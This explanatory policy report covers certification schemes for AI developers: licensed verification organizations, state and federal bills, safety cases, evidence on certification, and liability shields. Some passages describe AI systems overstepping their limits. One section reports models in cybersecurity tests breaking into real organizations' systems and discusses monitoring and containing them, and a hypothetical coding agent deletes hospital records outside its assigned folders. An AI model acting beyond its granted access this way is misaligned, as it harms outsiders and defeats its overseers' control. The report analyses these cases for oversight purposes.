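# Regulatory Benefits for AI Developers That Certify Their Safety Assurance Processes

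## What an opt-in certification scheme is

An opt-in certification scheme is a legal arrangement that companies may choose to join. An outside body examines the safety work of each company that joins, and the law treats those that pass more favorably than companies that stay out. Governments have run roughly similar schemes for medical devices, workplaces, pollution, aircraft and data security. Since 2025, legislators in several American states have been considering whether to offer one to AI developers, while a group in Congress would make the outside examination compulsory.

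An opt-in certification scheme has four parts. The first is a standard, which in the AI proposals mostly concerns the assurance process: the tests, reviews, records and sign-offs a developer uses to establish that a system is acceptably safe. The second is a certifier, public or private, with authority to decide whether a developer meets the standard. The third is a benefit for developers that pass, such as protection in a lawsuit, a faster review or fewer inspections. The fourth is a way for developers to lose that benefit, because one that passed in January may have retrained its model or cut its testing team by June. The benefit has to be proportionate to the standard, since developers have little reason to volunteer for a demanding standard if the benefit is trivial, and a generous benefit attached to a weak standard protects developers that have done little to earn it.

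Most of the recent American bills assign certification to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or approves to do this.

### Negligence, care and certificates

Most of the argument about AI certification concerns tort lawsuits, in which an injured person seeks money from whoever is responsible, even if the two had no contract. The most common tort claim is negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. The injured person, called the plaintiff, must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that it took less care than it should have, and that this failure caused an injury for which courts award money.

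The standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. A court can judge a surgeon or a bridge builder against long professional practice, but frontier AI has little of that. If a language model helped a criminal break into a hospital's records, a jury might have to decide years later, after hearing rival experts, whether a reasonable developer would have run more tests before release. With a certificate, the developer can settle part of that question in advance. Certification helps less against some defective-product claims, which a plaintiff can win without proving carelessness.

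In an audit, an outsider compares a company's records and conduct with stated criteria and reports the result. An audit can be complete even if the report is full of criticism. Certification is a formal finding, by a body with authority to make it, that a process, company or model meets a stated standard. Certifiers usually rely on audits, but an audit alone doesn't change anyone's legal position unless a statute gives it legal consequences.

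An opt-in certification scheme offers developers a benefit rather than imposing a duty. A developer that fails certification breaks no law, and its legal position is the same as before it applied. Certification is therefore like a safety course that may get a motorist cheaper insurance, and unlike a driving license, which motorists are required to hold. Many benefits of this sort are procedural, meaning that they change how the law applies a developer's underlying duties but not the duties themselves. For example, they may change who has to prove what in court or how often inspectors visit.

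### Audits, pledges and sandboxes

Several other arrangements resemble opt-in certification closely enough to cause confusion.

| Arrangement | May the developer decline? | Outside check | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in certification | Yes | Yes, against a stated standard | A better legal position while certified |
| Mandatory audit | No | Yes | Freedom from a penalty |
| Voluntary pledge | Yes | Usually none | Goodwill |
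| Regulatory sandbox | Yes | Supervision during a trial | Temporary relief from some rules |

Illinois SB 315 makes audits mandatory, so a developer there cannot lawfully refuse one, even if it would rather risk litigation. A pledge is the other extreme. The company writes it, and no court or agency has to treat the company better for making it, although a false promise to consumers can lead to a deception claim.

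A regulatory sandbox is the closest alternative to opt-in certification, because it is also voluntary and also offers legal relief. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires the state's economic development commissioner to plan an AI sandbox and report by January 1, 2028. Applicants would test a new product for a limited time and on a limited scale, under lighter licensing and regulatory requirements. A sandbox gives developers relief so that they can find out whether a product is safe, while certification gives it as a reward after they have done that work.

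### From regulatory markets to Ball's proposal

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI predates the current bills. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a system they called regulatory markets. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, license private regulators to work out how to reach them, and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. The argument for this is that legislatures and agencies lack the expertise to turn public demands into technical rules, while an industry that regulates itself is accountable to no one else.

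Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, took up the idea in 2025 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional and made joining optional. He credits Hadfield and Clark. He also discloses that the proposal draws on his work as a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that explores private governance of AI, and says that he had no hand in drafting any bill. His scheme runs in this order:

1. A state legislature authorizes a government body, such as the attorney general or a commission, to license private standard-setting organizations. Licensees must have technical and legal credibility and be independent of the industry.
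2. Developers that wish to may seek certification from one of these organizations, against safety and security standards that the organization publishes.
3. The organization audits each certified developer about once a year.
4. In return, the certified developer gets a safe harbor (a rule that protects a defendant who has met stated conditions) from all tort liability in that state.
5. The government body periodically audits the private organizations and decides whether to license them again.

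A developer can lose the protection in several ways. The safe harbor does not cover conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning far below ordinary care. The private organization can withdraw protection from a developer that breaches its standards. The government can also revoke the organization's license for negligence, and then every developer it certified loses protection at once. The safe harbor does cover ordinary negligence, so someone who could prove only that against a certified developer would recover nothing. The proposal therefore goes well beyond a procedural benefit, and the strictness of the certifier's standards would matter a great deal to anyone hurt.

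Ball defends the exchange partly by criticizing liability. He argues that judges and juries are poorly placed to settle technical questions on which leading experts disagree. He also argues that liability can discourage disclosure. A developer that discovers a very unlikely but potentially disastrous danger that would be expensive to prevent has a motive to keep it secret, because in court it would want to argue that the danger was not "reasonably foreseeable". This is a real weakness of liability, but certification fixes it only if developers trust that they will not lose their certificate for telling the certifier, and Ball's scheme contains no specific protection for developers that come forward.

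Ball also considers the most likely abuse, that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. His answer is the collective penalty, which he illustrates with an invented case. A certifier quietly excuses a client that is short of computing power from a compute-intensive fix for a well-known attack. Someone then uses the attack to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. Attorneys general investigate, and the certifier loses its license. The guilty client struggles to find another certifier, and an innocent client has to switch too. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. But in Ball's story the authorities act only after the theft, and apart from periodic relicensing reviews, his proposal includes no way to detect laxity earlier.

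Ball describes the plan as "all upside" for developers, since the worst that can happen is that they leave the scheme. Participation therefore depends on how much they fear tort claims. He had discounted that risk a year earlier but had come to consider it severe, though he acknowledges he may be wrong. He also concedes that a federal agency would probably license certifiers better than a state could. He proposed a state scheme because he expected little from Congress in the near term, and because nonprofit certifiers working across state lines could produce something like a national standard.

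### Virginia and Connecticut

State legislators have so far enacted much less than Ball proposed. California's SB 813 initially offered near-immunity for certified models in 2025, but the version that became law in September 2026 contains only a rule on evidence. Virginia and Connecticut have done even less.

Virginia has no scheme, but the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* orders a study of whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what it would do, with a report due on November 1, 2026. The commission must look at the size of the risks from AI systems in use in the state, existing standards, practice elsewhere, cost, and whether identifiable and measurable metrics for levels of risk exist. Without such metrics, a certifier would have little to certify against, so their absence would be hard to overcome. The commission will examine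 licensing only if it favors a framework, and would then also consider whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another state body could run it.

Connecticut went further and passed a pilot program. Fathom welcomed the vote and called Connecticut the second state to advance the IVO model, while Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* described it as the first to establish a third-party testing system. These descriptions are compatible if Fathom counts Virginia, which had ordered only a study, as the first state. The Virginia and Connecticut legislatures both describe IVOs as assessing adherence to "standards reflecting best practices for the prevention of personal injury", which suggests a common template.

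The pilot first appeared in SB 5, the online safety bill that also contains the sandbox plan. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), HB 5222 replaced that version with substantially similar provisions. Legislators passed both bills in May 2026, and Pluribus News reported that Governor Ned Lamont was expected to sign the online safety measure. The pilot's operative terms are now in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which came out of HB 5222.

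That section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection runs the pilot "within available appropriations", so the act guarantees no funding. The department may approve at most five IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own standard for the department to approve or reject. The applicant lists the harms it intends to prevent and, for each risk, proposes a definition of the acceptable level, metrics, target values, and a protocol for checking that verified models still meet them. An approved IVO must report to the department every year and have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use, or deployment setting.

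The benefit to developers is narrow. A developer may introduce evidence of its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by the model, and only when the suit concerns a harm that the state approved the IVO to assess. The evidence is inadmissible in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption or defense in those cases. The act also does not specify how much weight a court should give the certificate in a private suit. American courts generally already admit evidence that a defendant followed industry practice, so Connecticut may be giving developers little beyond some certainty that the judge will let the jury see the evidence of verification.

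The evidence rule does not apply if the developer acted willfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to carry out a corrective action that the IVO required. This disqualification is loosely drafted. Read literally, it removes the whole rule, including the part that keeps certificates out of state enforcement cases, so ordinary evidence law would apply to a reckless developer in those cases too. Legislators presumably meant such a developer to lose the rule's benefit but remain subject to its restriction.

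The consumer protection commissioner may also suspend or remove an IVO if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a model it verified caused the kind of harm its program was supposed to prevent and that harm reflects a material flaw in the program. By December 31, 2028, the department must evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation. One suggested criterion is the level of industry participation, which will be worth watching because the benefit is so modest.

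### Compulsory verification in Congress

Congress has moved sooner than Ball expected, and toward compulsory verification. Section 112 of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have required large frontier developers to retain an IVO licensed by the director of a federal AI standards center, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the idea in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

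The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed that framework.

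For "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, the bill adds an IVO, which assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections. The IVO would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

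All of this is mandatory. A very large developer that declined to retain an IVO would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The bill gives developers no relief from liability in exchange. Under the bill, the IVO produces reports and opinions rather than a certificate, and an adverse one carries no fine by itself.

The bill's liability shield protects the IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from suits over losses that result from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The one exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its statutory obligations and the applicable rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed such misconduct. Ball wanted to shield developers and discipline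 their certifiers, but this bill leaves developers exposed to liability and makes certifiers answer mainly to the officials who license them.

The bill makes verification compulsory, which brings it closer than Ball's proposal to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark described. Its supporters seem comfortable with either voluntary or compulsory verification. Fathom, which had praised Connecticut's voluntary pilot, also backs the federal bill, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, favors the bill in large part because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and leaves the assessment to licensed organizations. Both arguments are about who should set and apply the standard, and neither addresses whether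 joining should be voluntary.

The federal bill would also displace some state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the statutes this provision targets. Connecticut's pilot would probably survive because it imposes no obligations on developers that don't join. The two schemes would also overlap little. An IVO under the federal bill would look at incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, while an IVO in Connecticut could certify against a single injury of the kind that leads to an ordinary lawsuit.

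## What is certified and what a certificate shows

An IVO in Connecticut would verify individual AI models, while an IVO under the federal FRONTIER Act would mostly assess a developer's risk framework and safeguards. A judge, customer or regulator who relies on a certificate therefore needs to know what the certifier examined.

A process certificate covers the assurance process behind a release. A company certificate covers whether the organization has the staff, rules, budget and management to do safety work on whatever it builds. A model certificate covers one AI system, usually one version used in a stated way, and comes closest to a finding that the product is safe.

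Suppose a developer has a large testing team and a written rule that every model gets six weeks of tests. A certifier certifies the company in January. In April a rival launches a product, and the developer rushes out a coding model after one week of tests. The company still has the team and the rule, so its certificate still looks accurate. An audit of the coding model's testing process would reveal the missing five weeks. But only someone who tested the model itself could tell whether the shorter testing had missed a safety problem, because how well a model was tested doesn't establish whether it is safe.

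Model certificates are also the most expensive to maintain, since the certifier has to start again with every release. A company certificate can last for years, but it provides the least information about the product that injured someone.

### The object of certification in SB 813

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), as amended on March 26 of that year, did not settle on one of these. Its certifier was a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), an earlier name for an IVO. The bill told MROs to certify that developers exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices, which is a finding about conduct. The same list of duties told them to "decertify" models and applications that fell short, but did not mention certifying a model. Other clauses referred to "certified labs" and "certified developers". The legal benefit, however, depended on whether the model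 had a certificate at the time of the injury. An MRO could have certified a developer's care, as instructed, and left a court to decide whether that counted as certifying the model that caused the injury.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, noted that it was unclear whether MROs would certify developers, their products or both. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to amendments under which MROs would certify specific models and applications, "not individuals or entities". The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the resulting text of May 1. MROs would still "ensure" that developers took heightened care, but they would certify the model, and this would create a presumption that its developer had used reasonable care.

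Negligence is about conduct, and a model certificate is only indirect evidence of conduct because how a model turns out also depends on luck. A process certificate would have supported the presumption more directly. But a model certificate concerns the thing that caused the injury, and it stops a developer from using its good reputation to defend a product it hardly tested.

By June 2026 the bill was more ambitious. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version with two levels of audit, both of the AI system or model itself. The lower level would have checked compliance with state law. At the higher level, an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. It's hard to see how a cautious certifier could have agreed to "will maintain", because that covers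 the future behavior of a product that its developer might soon change.

The governor signed a much narrower text on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a "covered AI audit" examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs around its AI to obey state law. "Systems" here appears to mean the company's arrangements for managing its AI, so the auditor examines process. The definition also limits the audit to what state law requires. SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and an auditor could check the controls behind one. Testing that no California statute requires would fall outside the definition. The enacted law still defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model, so the state will choose auditors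 partly for a skill that a covered audit may not need.

### What a developer could show an auditor

California's Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards and frameworks and publish criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028. Developers already have, or could soon prepare, several kinds of material for an auditor to examine.

The most demanding is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. It has to state its objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the conclusion holds). The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Safety cases came from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transportation, where accidents from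 the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible safety case for a frontier model. The objective is to keep the model's yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. Experts identify those capabilities, and the developer supplies test results and a report from outside specialists who attacked the model. The scope includes how the public gets access to the model and how the developer monitors for misuse.

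An outsider can challenge each step of the argument. The experts may have missed a capability, the tests may have been too easy, or the conclusion may not follow from the results. The risk figure is the weak point because nobody can observe a one-in-ten-million annual risk in a product a few months old, so the figure rests on a series of expert judgments. Critics have long said that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and the shortage of evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

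A published frontier framework is easier to audit because it sets out how the company will assess and reduce the risks of all its frontier models, and an auditor can compare those promises with the company's records. Illinois SB 315, which requires such audits, is a good guide to what the auditor would produce. According to the California Assembly committee's summary of the bill, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report. These requirements do not include a conclusion that a model is safe.

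A developer can follow a bad framework faithfully, so Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case has to justify the framework as well as show that the company complied with it. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would address the same weakness through an independent evaluator, who would read the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, and publish a review that included any disagreement with the company's overall assessment of the risk. The evaluator could then report that a company had kept all its promises but was still taking too much risk.

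The third candidate is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. The organization has to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself, correct what goes wrong and have senior management review the results. An outside certifier checks that these routines exist and that people follow them. The standard sets no maximum level of risk for a model, so two certified companies may accept very different levels of risk.

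Workplace safety standards have the same limitation. In LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from a certification company, Martin Cottam, who chaired the international committee for those standards, says that certification requires only a management system that meets the standard, not any particular level of safety performance. In workplaces, though, researchers can check whether certified organizations are safer by counting injuries.

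### Selection and effect

Certified workplaces might have fewer injuries because certification made them safer (an effect) or because safer workplaces were more likely to apply (selection). A researcher who compares only the final injury rates can't distinguish the two explanations.

In a hypothetical group of 100 factories of equal size, 50 are careful and each have four injuries a year, and 50 are careless and have eight. Only the careful ones get certified. The table gives injuries per factory in the years before and after certification, under three assumptions.

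| Assumption | Certified, before | Certified, after | Uncertified, before | Uncertified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification changes nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Better machinery helps everyone | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Certification reduces injuries | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Certified factories end up much safer in every row, but certification improves safety only in the last one. In the machinery row, injuries fall by a quarter both at certified factories and everywhere else. To find an effect, a researcher has to compare the change in the certified group with the change in a similar uncertified group over the same period, a method known as difference-in-differences.

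Certification can help a customer choose a safer supplier even if it only selects factories that were already safer. But a legislature that grants benefits in return for certification should care whether certification itself improves safety. If it doesn't, the law rewards careful companies for what they were already doing, without reducing injuries.

OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for managing workplace safety before ISO 45001 replaced it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces that adopted OHSAS 18001. They linked confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification companies to US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces. They then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed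 in each group. By their estimate, certification cut total injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases in which the worker had to transfer jobs or accept restricted duties by 24 percent.

They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard. Cottam, describing a draft that had not yet been peer reviewed, says that each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years by 21 percent. Each more serious case, involving lost time, lowered them by 36 percent. So in the United States, certified workplaces were safer to begin with and then improved further.

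The evidence has limits, though. The ten certification companies supplied about 1,300 certifications, but the government surveys only a sample of workplaces each year. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*, a brochure from another certifier, says the research centered on roughly 300 certified establishments. Matching also can't account for every difference between workplaces. A new manager who takes safety seriously might both apply for a certificate and reduce injuries in other ways, and those reductions would be wrongly attributed to certification. According to Cottam, the draft's estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise, and the research did not establish how certification changed the way people worked.

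By contrast, a Danish study found little change in accident risk after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was already 14 percent lower among adopters two years before certification, and it was 15 percent lower three years after. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall.

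That looks like selection with no effect. But Dyreborg and colleagues mention that companies may have made their improvements while preparing for the certifier's visit. If they did, the prospect of certification made people safer even though the certificate itself added nothing, and a study that starts counting on the date of the certificate would miss that benefit. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The American and Danish results could also both be right, since the countries differ and the Danish study concentrates on severe accidents.

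*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a 2021 survey to compare matched pairs of certified and uncertified workplaces in Korea. The certified workplaces had a more safety-friendly internal environment but no significant difference in injuries or deaths. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a single survey can't track changes over time and ISO 45001 was still new. It does suggest that a workplace can have better paperwork without having fewer injuries. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, based on a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, identified a small group of certified workplaces with many safety procedures but little prevention, which may mean the procedures were mostly for show.

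In the United States and Denmark, the evidence that safer companies seek certification seems firmer than the evidence that certification makes companies safer. Even the first pattern does not always hold. Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which companies that sought certification had worse accident records than others. The same methods are unlikely to settle the question for frontier AI, because there are too few frontier developers to provide a large pool of similar uncertified companies, and the disasters that worry legislators most are too rare to compare statistically.

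### Chemical plants and privacy seals

The American chemical industry is a closer comparison with AI because its companies first wrote their own safety program and later brought in outside certifiers. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, launched the program, Responsible Care, in 1988 and required all its members to adopt it. In an early study, published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that participants tended to pollute more than other companies in the same industry, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). King and Lenox argued that if there are no penalties, a company can adopt a program without carrying it out.

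Campaigners had already found signs of this. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group called 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

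From 2005 every member had to get independent certification and renew it every three years. Li and colleagues tested whether this reduced accidents, using 21,741 yearly observations of 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010. They compared participating plants with statistically similar plants outside the program, before and after the change, and adjusted for the possibility that different kinds of companies chose to join. They found no statistically significant effect on either work-related accidents overall or fatal ones alone.

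This was a conference paper, and a statistically insignificant result does not prove that the true effect was zero. Li and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Earlier research had found that Responsible Care reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001, before independent certification, so certification may have had little room to reduce them further. The program had been failing on pollution, however, and other research found that participants cut pollution by more than nonparticipants after independent certification began. On this reading, outside certification helps most where companies have not been keeping their promises, and adds little where they are already careful out of self-interest.

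Frontier AI developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies of 2005. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so certification would add an outside check to an existing process. If Li and colleagues are right, the value of certification will depend on how well developers follow their frameworks now, which is hard to know without an audit.

Selection can also work against the public when the worst candidates are the keenest to join, a problem called adverse selection. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used data on website safety to examine sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified online privacy practices. He found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He attributed this to certifiers issuing seals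 without much checking. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than a famous site that customers already trust, and it will get one if the requirements are easy to meet.

In the factory example, this would mean that careless factories applied and careful ones didn't. Strict standards are the main protection, since a careless factory that can't pass has no reason to pay for an attempt. The choice of benefit also affects who applies. OHSAS certification appealed to companies that wanted to look reliable to customers. Protection from lawsuits would appeal most to developers that expect to be sued, some of them because their products are dangerous. A liability benefit could therefore attract a riskier group than a badge of quality would, so the American evidence of favorable selection may not apply.

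Firms can receive a benefit before they earn a certificate. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* studied a program that paid employers as they worked through it, without requiring them to finish. The evaluation found some evidence of fewer injuries, but only among firms with particular characteristics, and the results varied with the type of injury and the length of follow-up.

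### Malta's voluntary scheme

Malta has tried voluntary certification of technology at a national level. Its Digital Innovation Authority began with blockchain and related systems. The country later extended the legislation to critical systems, and the authority issued guidelines for systems that use AI. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme as, to the best of its authors' knowledge, the first AI assurance framework that a national authority had put into operation. The paper is an insiders' account, since its authors designed the scheme and three of the six held senior posts at the authority.

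The Maltese scheme examines technology rather than the company behind it. Ellul and colleagues argue that a general requirement to certify AI would make little sense, because the same software might recommend films in one product and decide who gets insurance in another, and because no clear line separates AI from other software. They would make certification voluntary by default and let each sector's regulator require it where the stakes are high.

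Malta's financial regulator required the authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and its health authority required one for the national COVID-19 contact-tracing app. These examples show that regulators found the audits useful, but not how many companies would volunteer, since the companies had no choice. They also suggest that a voluntary scheme can be useful beyond the companies that volunteer, by developing auditors and procedures that another regulator later requires companies to use.

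### A model that changes after certification

Suppose a certifier approves a general-purpose model in January. In February the developer trains it further, using 2 percent of the original training compute, to make it better at operating other software. In March a pharmacy chain connects it to its ordering system. In June the model orders the wrong drug, and a patient is injured. The January certificate may no longer cover the model.

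The March 2025 version of SB 813 left this to the MRO, whose plan had to include "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". Buhl and colleagues sketch how such a threshold might work, with a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added software tools, and for further training of up to about 10 percent of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. February's training would fall well below the limit, but computing power is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, since even a short course of training can remove a safeguard.

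The pharmacy connection raises a separate difficulty because the pharmacy, not the developer, changed how people used the model. If the original safety case assumed a chatbot that only answers questions, it doesn't cover drug orders, and neither does the certificate, even though the model is the same one the certifier tested. Connecticut's test of material change, which covers intended use and deployment setting, suits this case better. But someone has to decide what counts as material, and a developer that could lose its legal protection has a reason to call the change minor.

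If every update to a model cancels its certificate, developers will postpone useful fixes or stay out of the scheme, but if few updates do, the certificate will come to describe a model that nobody uses any more. A process certificate avoids much of this problem because the certifier can check whether the developer had a sensible rule for deciding when to retest and whether it followed that rule. However, nobody outside the company has then checked the updated model itself. The US Food and Drug Administration's Pre-Cert pilot, which assessed software companies as well as their products, was partly a response to frequent updates of this kind.

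Ellul and colleagues describe a technique that might help, in which separate software monitors an AI system as it runs and keeps it within set limits, whatever the system has learned. For example, a certifier could examine a rule that no order may exceed a given dose, and the findings would still hold after any amount of retraining, as long as the developer doesn't change the limits. This works for harms that someone can define in advance, but helps much less with a chatbot that gives bad advice in many different ways.

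### When the safety tests do the damage

In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of real organizations because the tests were set up incorrectly. The evaluations were part of the developer's assurance process. This is a problem for certification because a developer that ran fewer dangerous tests would have exposed outsiders to less of this risk, but a certifier that simply counted tests would have given that developer a lower rating.

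A model certificate might not have covered these break-ins, because they happened in testing and model certification usually supports a decision to release. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, though they say that safety cases could also inform decisions during development, such as whether to begin a training run. A developer that prepared a safety case only for the public version of its model would have made no argument about what the model could reach from inside a test.

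A process audit could catch the mistake, but only if its standard covers how staff run the tests as well as which tests they run. An auditor would need to check that the test environment had no unintended route to the internet, that someone watched the model while it worked and could stop it, and that the developer had a plan for telling outsiders if something escaped. The auditor would also have reason to doubt the results, because if a test environment differs from its written description, the score may not measure what the developer claims. Any certificate that relied on that score would need review.

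California's enacted evidence rule could apply here, because it covers lawsuits over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system. An organization that suffered a break-in might sue, and the developer might respond that an auditor had examined its testing controls under a recognized standard. The law treats the fact that such an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive, and does not require the auditor to have been satisfied. The plaintiff could use the same audit against the developer, especially if the auditor had warned about the test environment and the developer had done nothing.

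## Liability limits, from immunity to evidence of care

Some American bills would let an AI developer use a certificate to end a lawsuit, while others would only let the jury consider the certificate as evidence. A hypothetical accident is the easiest way to show the differences.

A hospital uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands, to free up space on its servers. The agent deletes the patient records and their backups, and rebuilding them costs $40 million. The model held a valid certificate at the time, but its developer had skipped a test of whether the agent would delete files outside its assigned folders. A careful firm would have run that test, which would have revealed the fault. An internal email shows that managers dropped it to save a week before launch. They didn't know an accident was likely, so this is ordinary negligence rather than recklessness,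 which requires consciously ignoring a serious risk.

We also assume that the hospital's contract lets it sue for negligence and that the court treats the lost records as damaged property. If either assumption were false, a real case could end before the certificate came up.

### Five kinds of protection

Without a certification statute, the hospital has to persuade the jury that each element of negligence is more likely true than not. The email and an expert witness would probably be enough, and the hospital would recover its $40 million.

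Immunity is the strongest protection. If the developer shows that it qualifies, the judge dismisses the claim, often before the hospital has seen any internal documents, so the hospital may never learn of the email. The hospital can still argue that the developer doesn't qualify or that an exception applies, such as one for deliberate harm. It can also sue someone who has no immunity, perhaps the contractor that set up the agent.

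A complete affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the plaintiff has proved everything it needs to, provided the defendant proves some additional fact. Here the developer has to prove that its certificate covered this version of the model on the day of the accident. The hospital can dispute that, but the skipped test no longer matters. Because the defense depends on one document, a judge can rule without a trial if nobody disputes it, so the case can end almost as early as it would under immunity.

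Under a cap on damages, the hospital can still sue and win. The hospital must prove negligence as usual, and if the developer proves that it qualifies for the cap, the court limits the award. With a cap of $10 million, the hospital would bear the other $30 million of its loss. The federal SAFETY Act caps liability for sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology, but none of the AI laws and bills compared below uses a cap.

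Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, the developer has to prove only that the model was certified, and the court then assumes that the developer was careful. The hospital may use the email and the expert to rebut that assumption, and how much it has to prove depends on the kind of presumption.

Under the weakest protection, the certificate is a piece of evidence. The jury considers it along with the other evidence and may give it a lot of weight or none. The hospital has to prove negligence with or without this protection.

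### What a presumption does to the burden of proof

A party to a civil trial can have two separate burdens on a disputed point. The burden of producing evidence requires it to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to decide in its favor. If it can't, the judge decides the point against it. The burden of proof requires it to persuade the jury, so the party loses the point if the jury finds both sides equally convincing.

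Some presumptions in California law shift only the burden of producing evidence, and others shift the burden of proof. The presumption that a correctly addressed and properly mailed letter arrived shifts only the burden of producing evidence. If the addressee testifies that the letter never came, the presumption disappears and the jury decides from the evidence alone. If the presumption shifted the burden of proof, the addressee would have to persuade the jury that the letter probably never arrived, and an undecided jury would have to find that it did.

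SB 813 gained a presumption of due care in April 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the wording that Senator McNerney accepted, under which certifying a model would create "a rebuttable presumption of due care on the part of the developer". A plaintiff could overcome it "by the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption".

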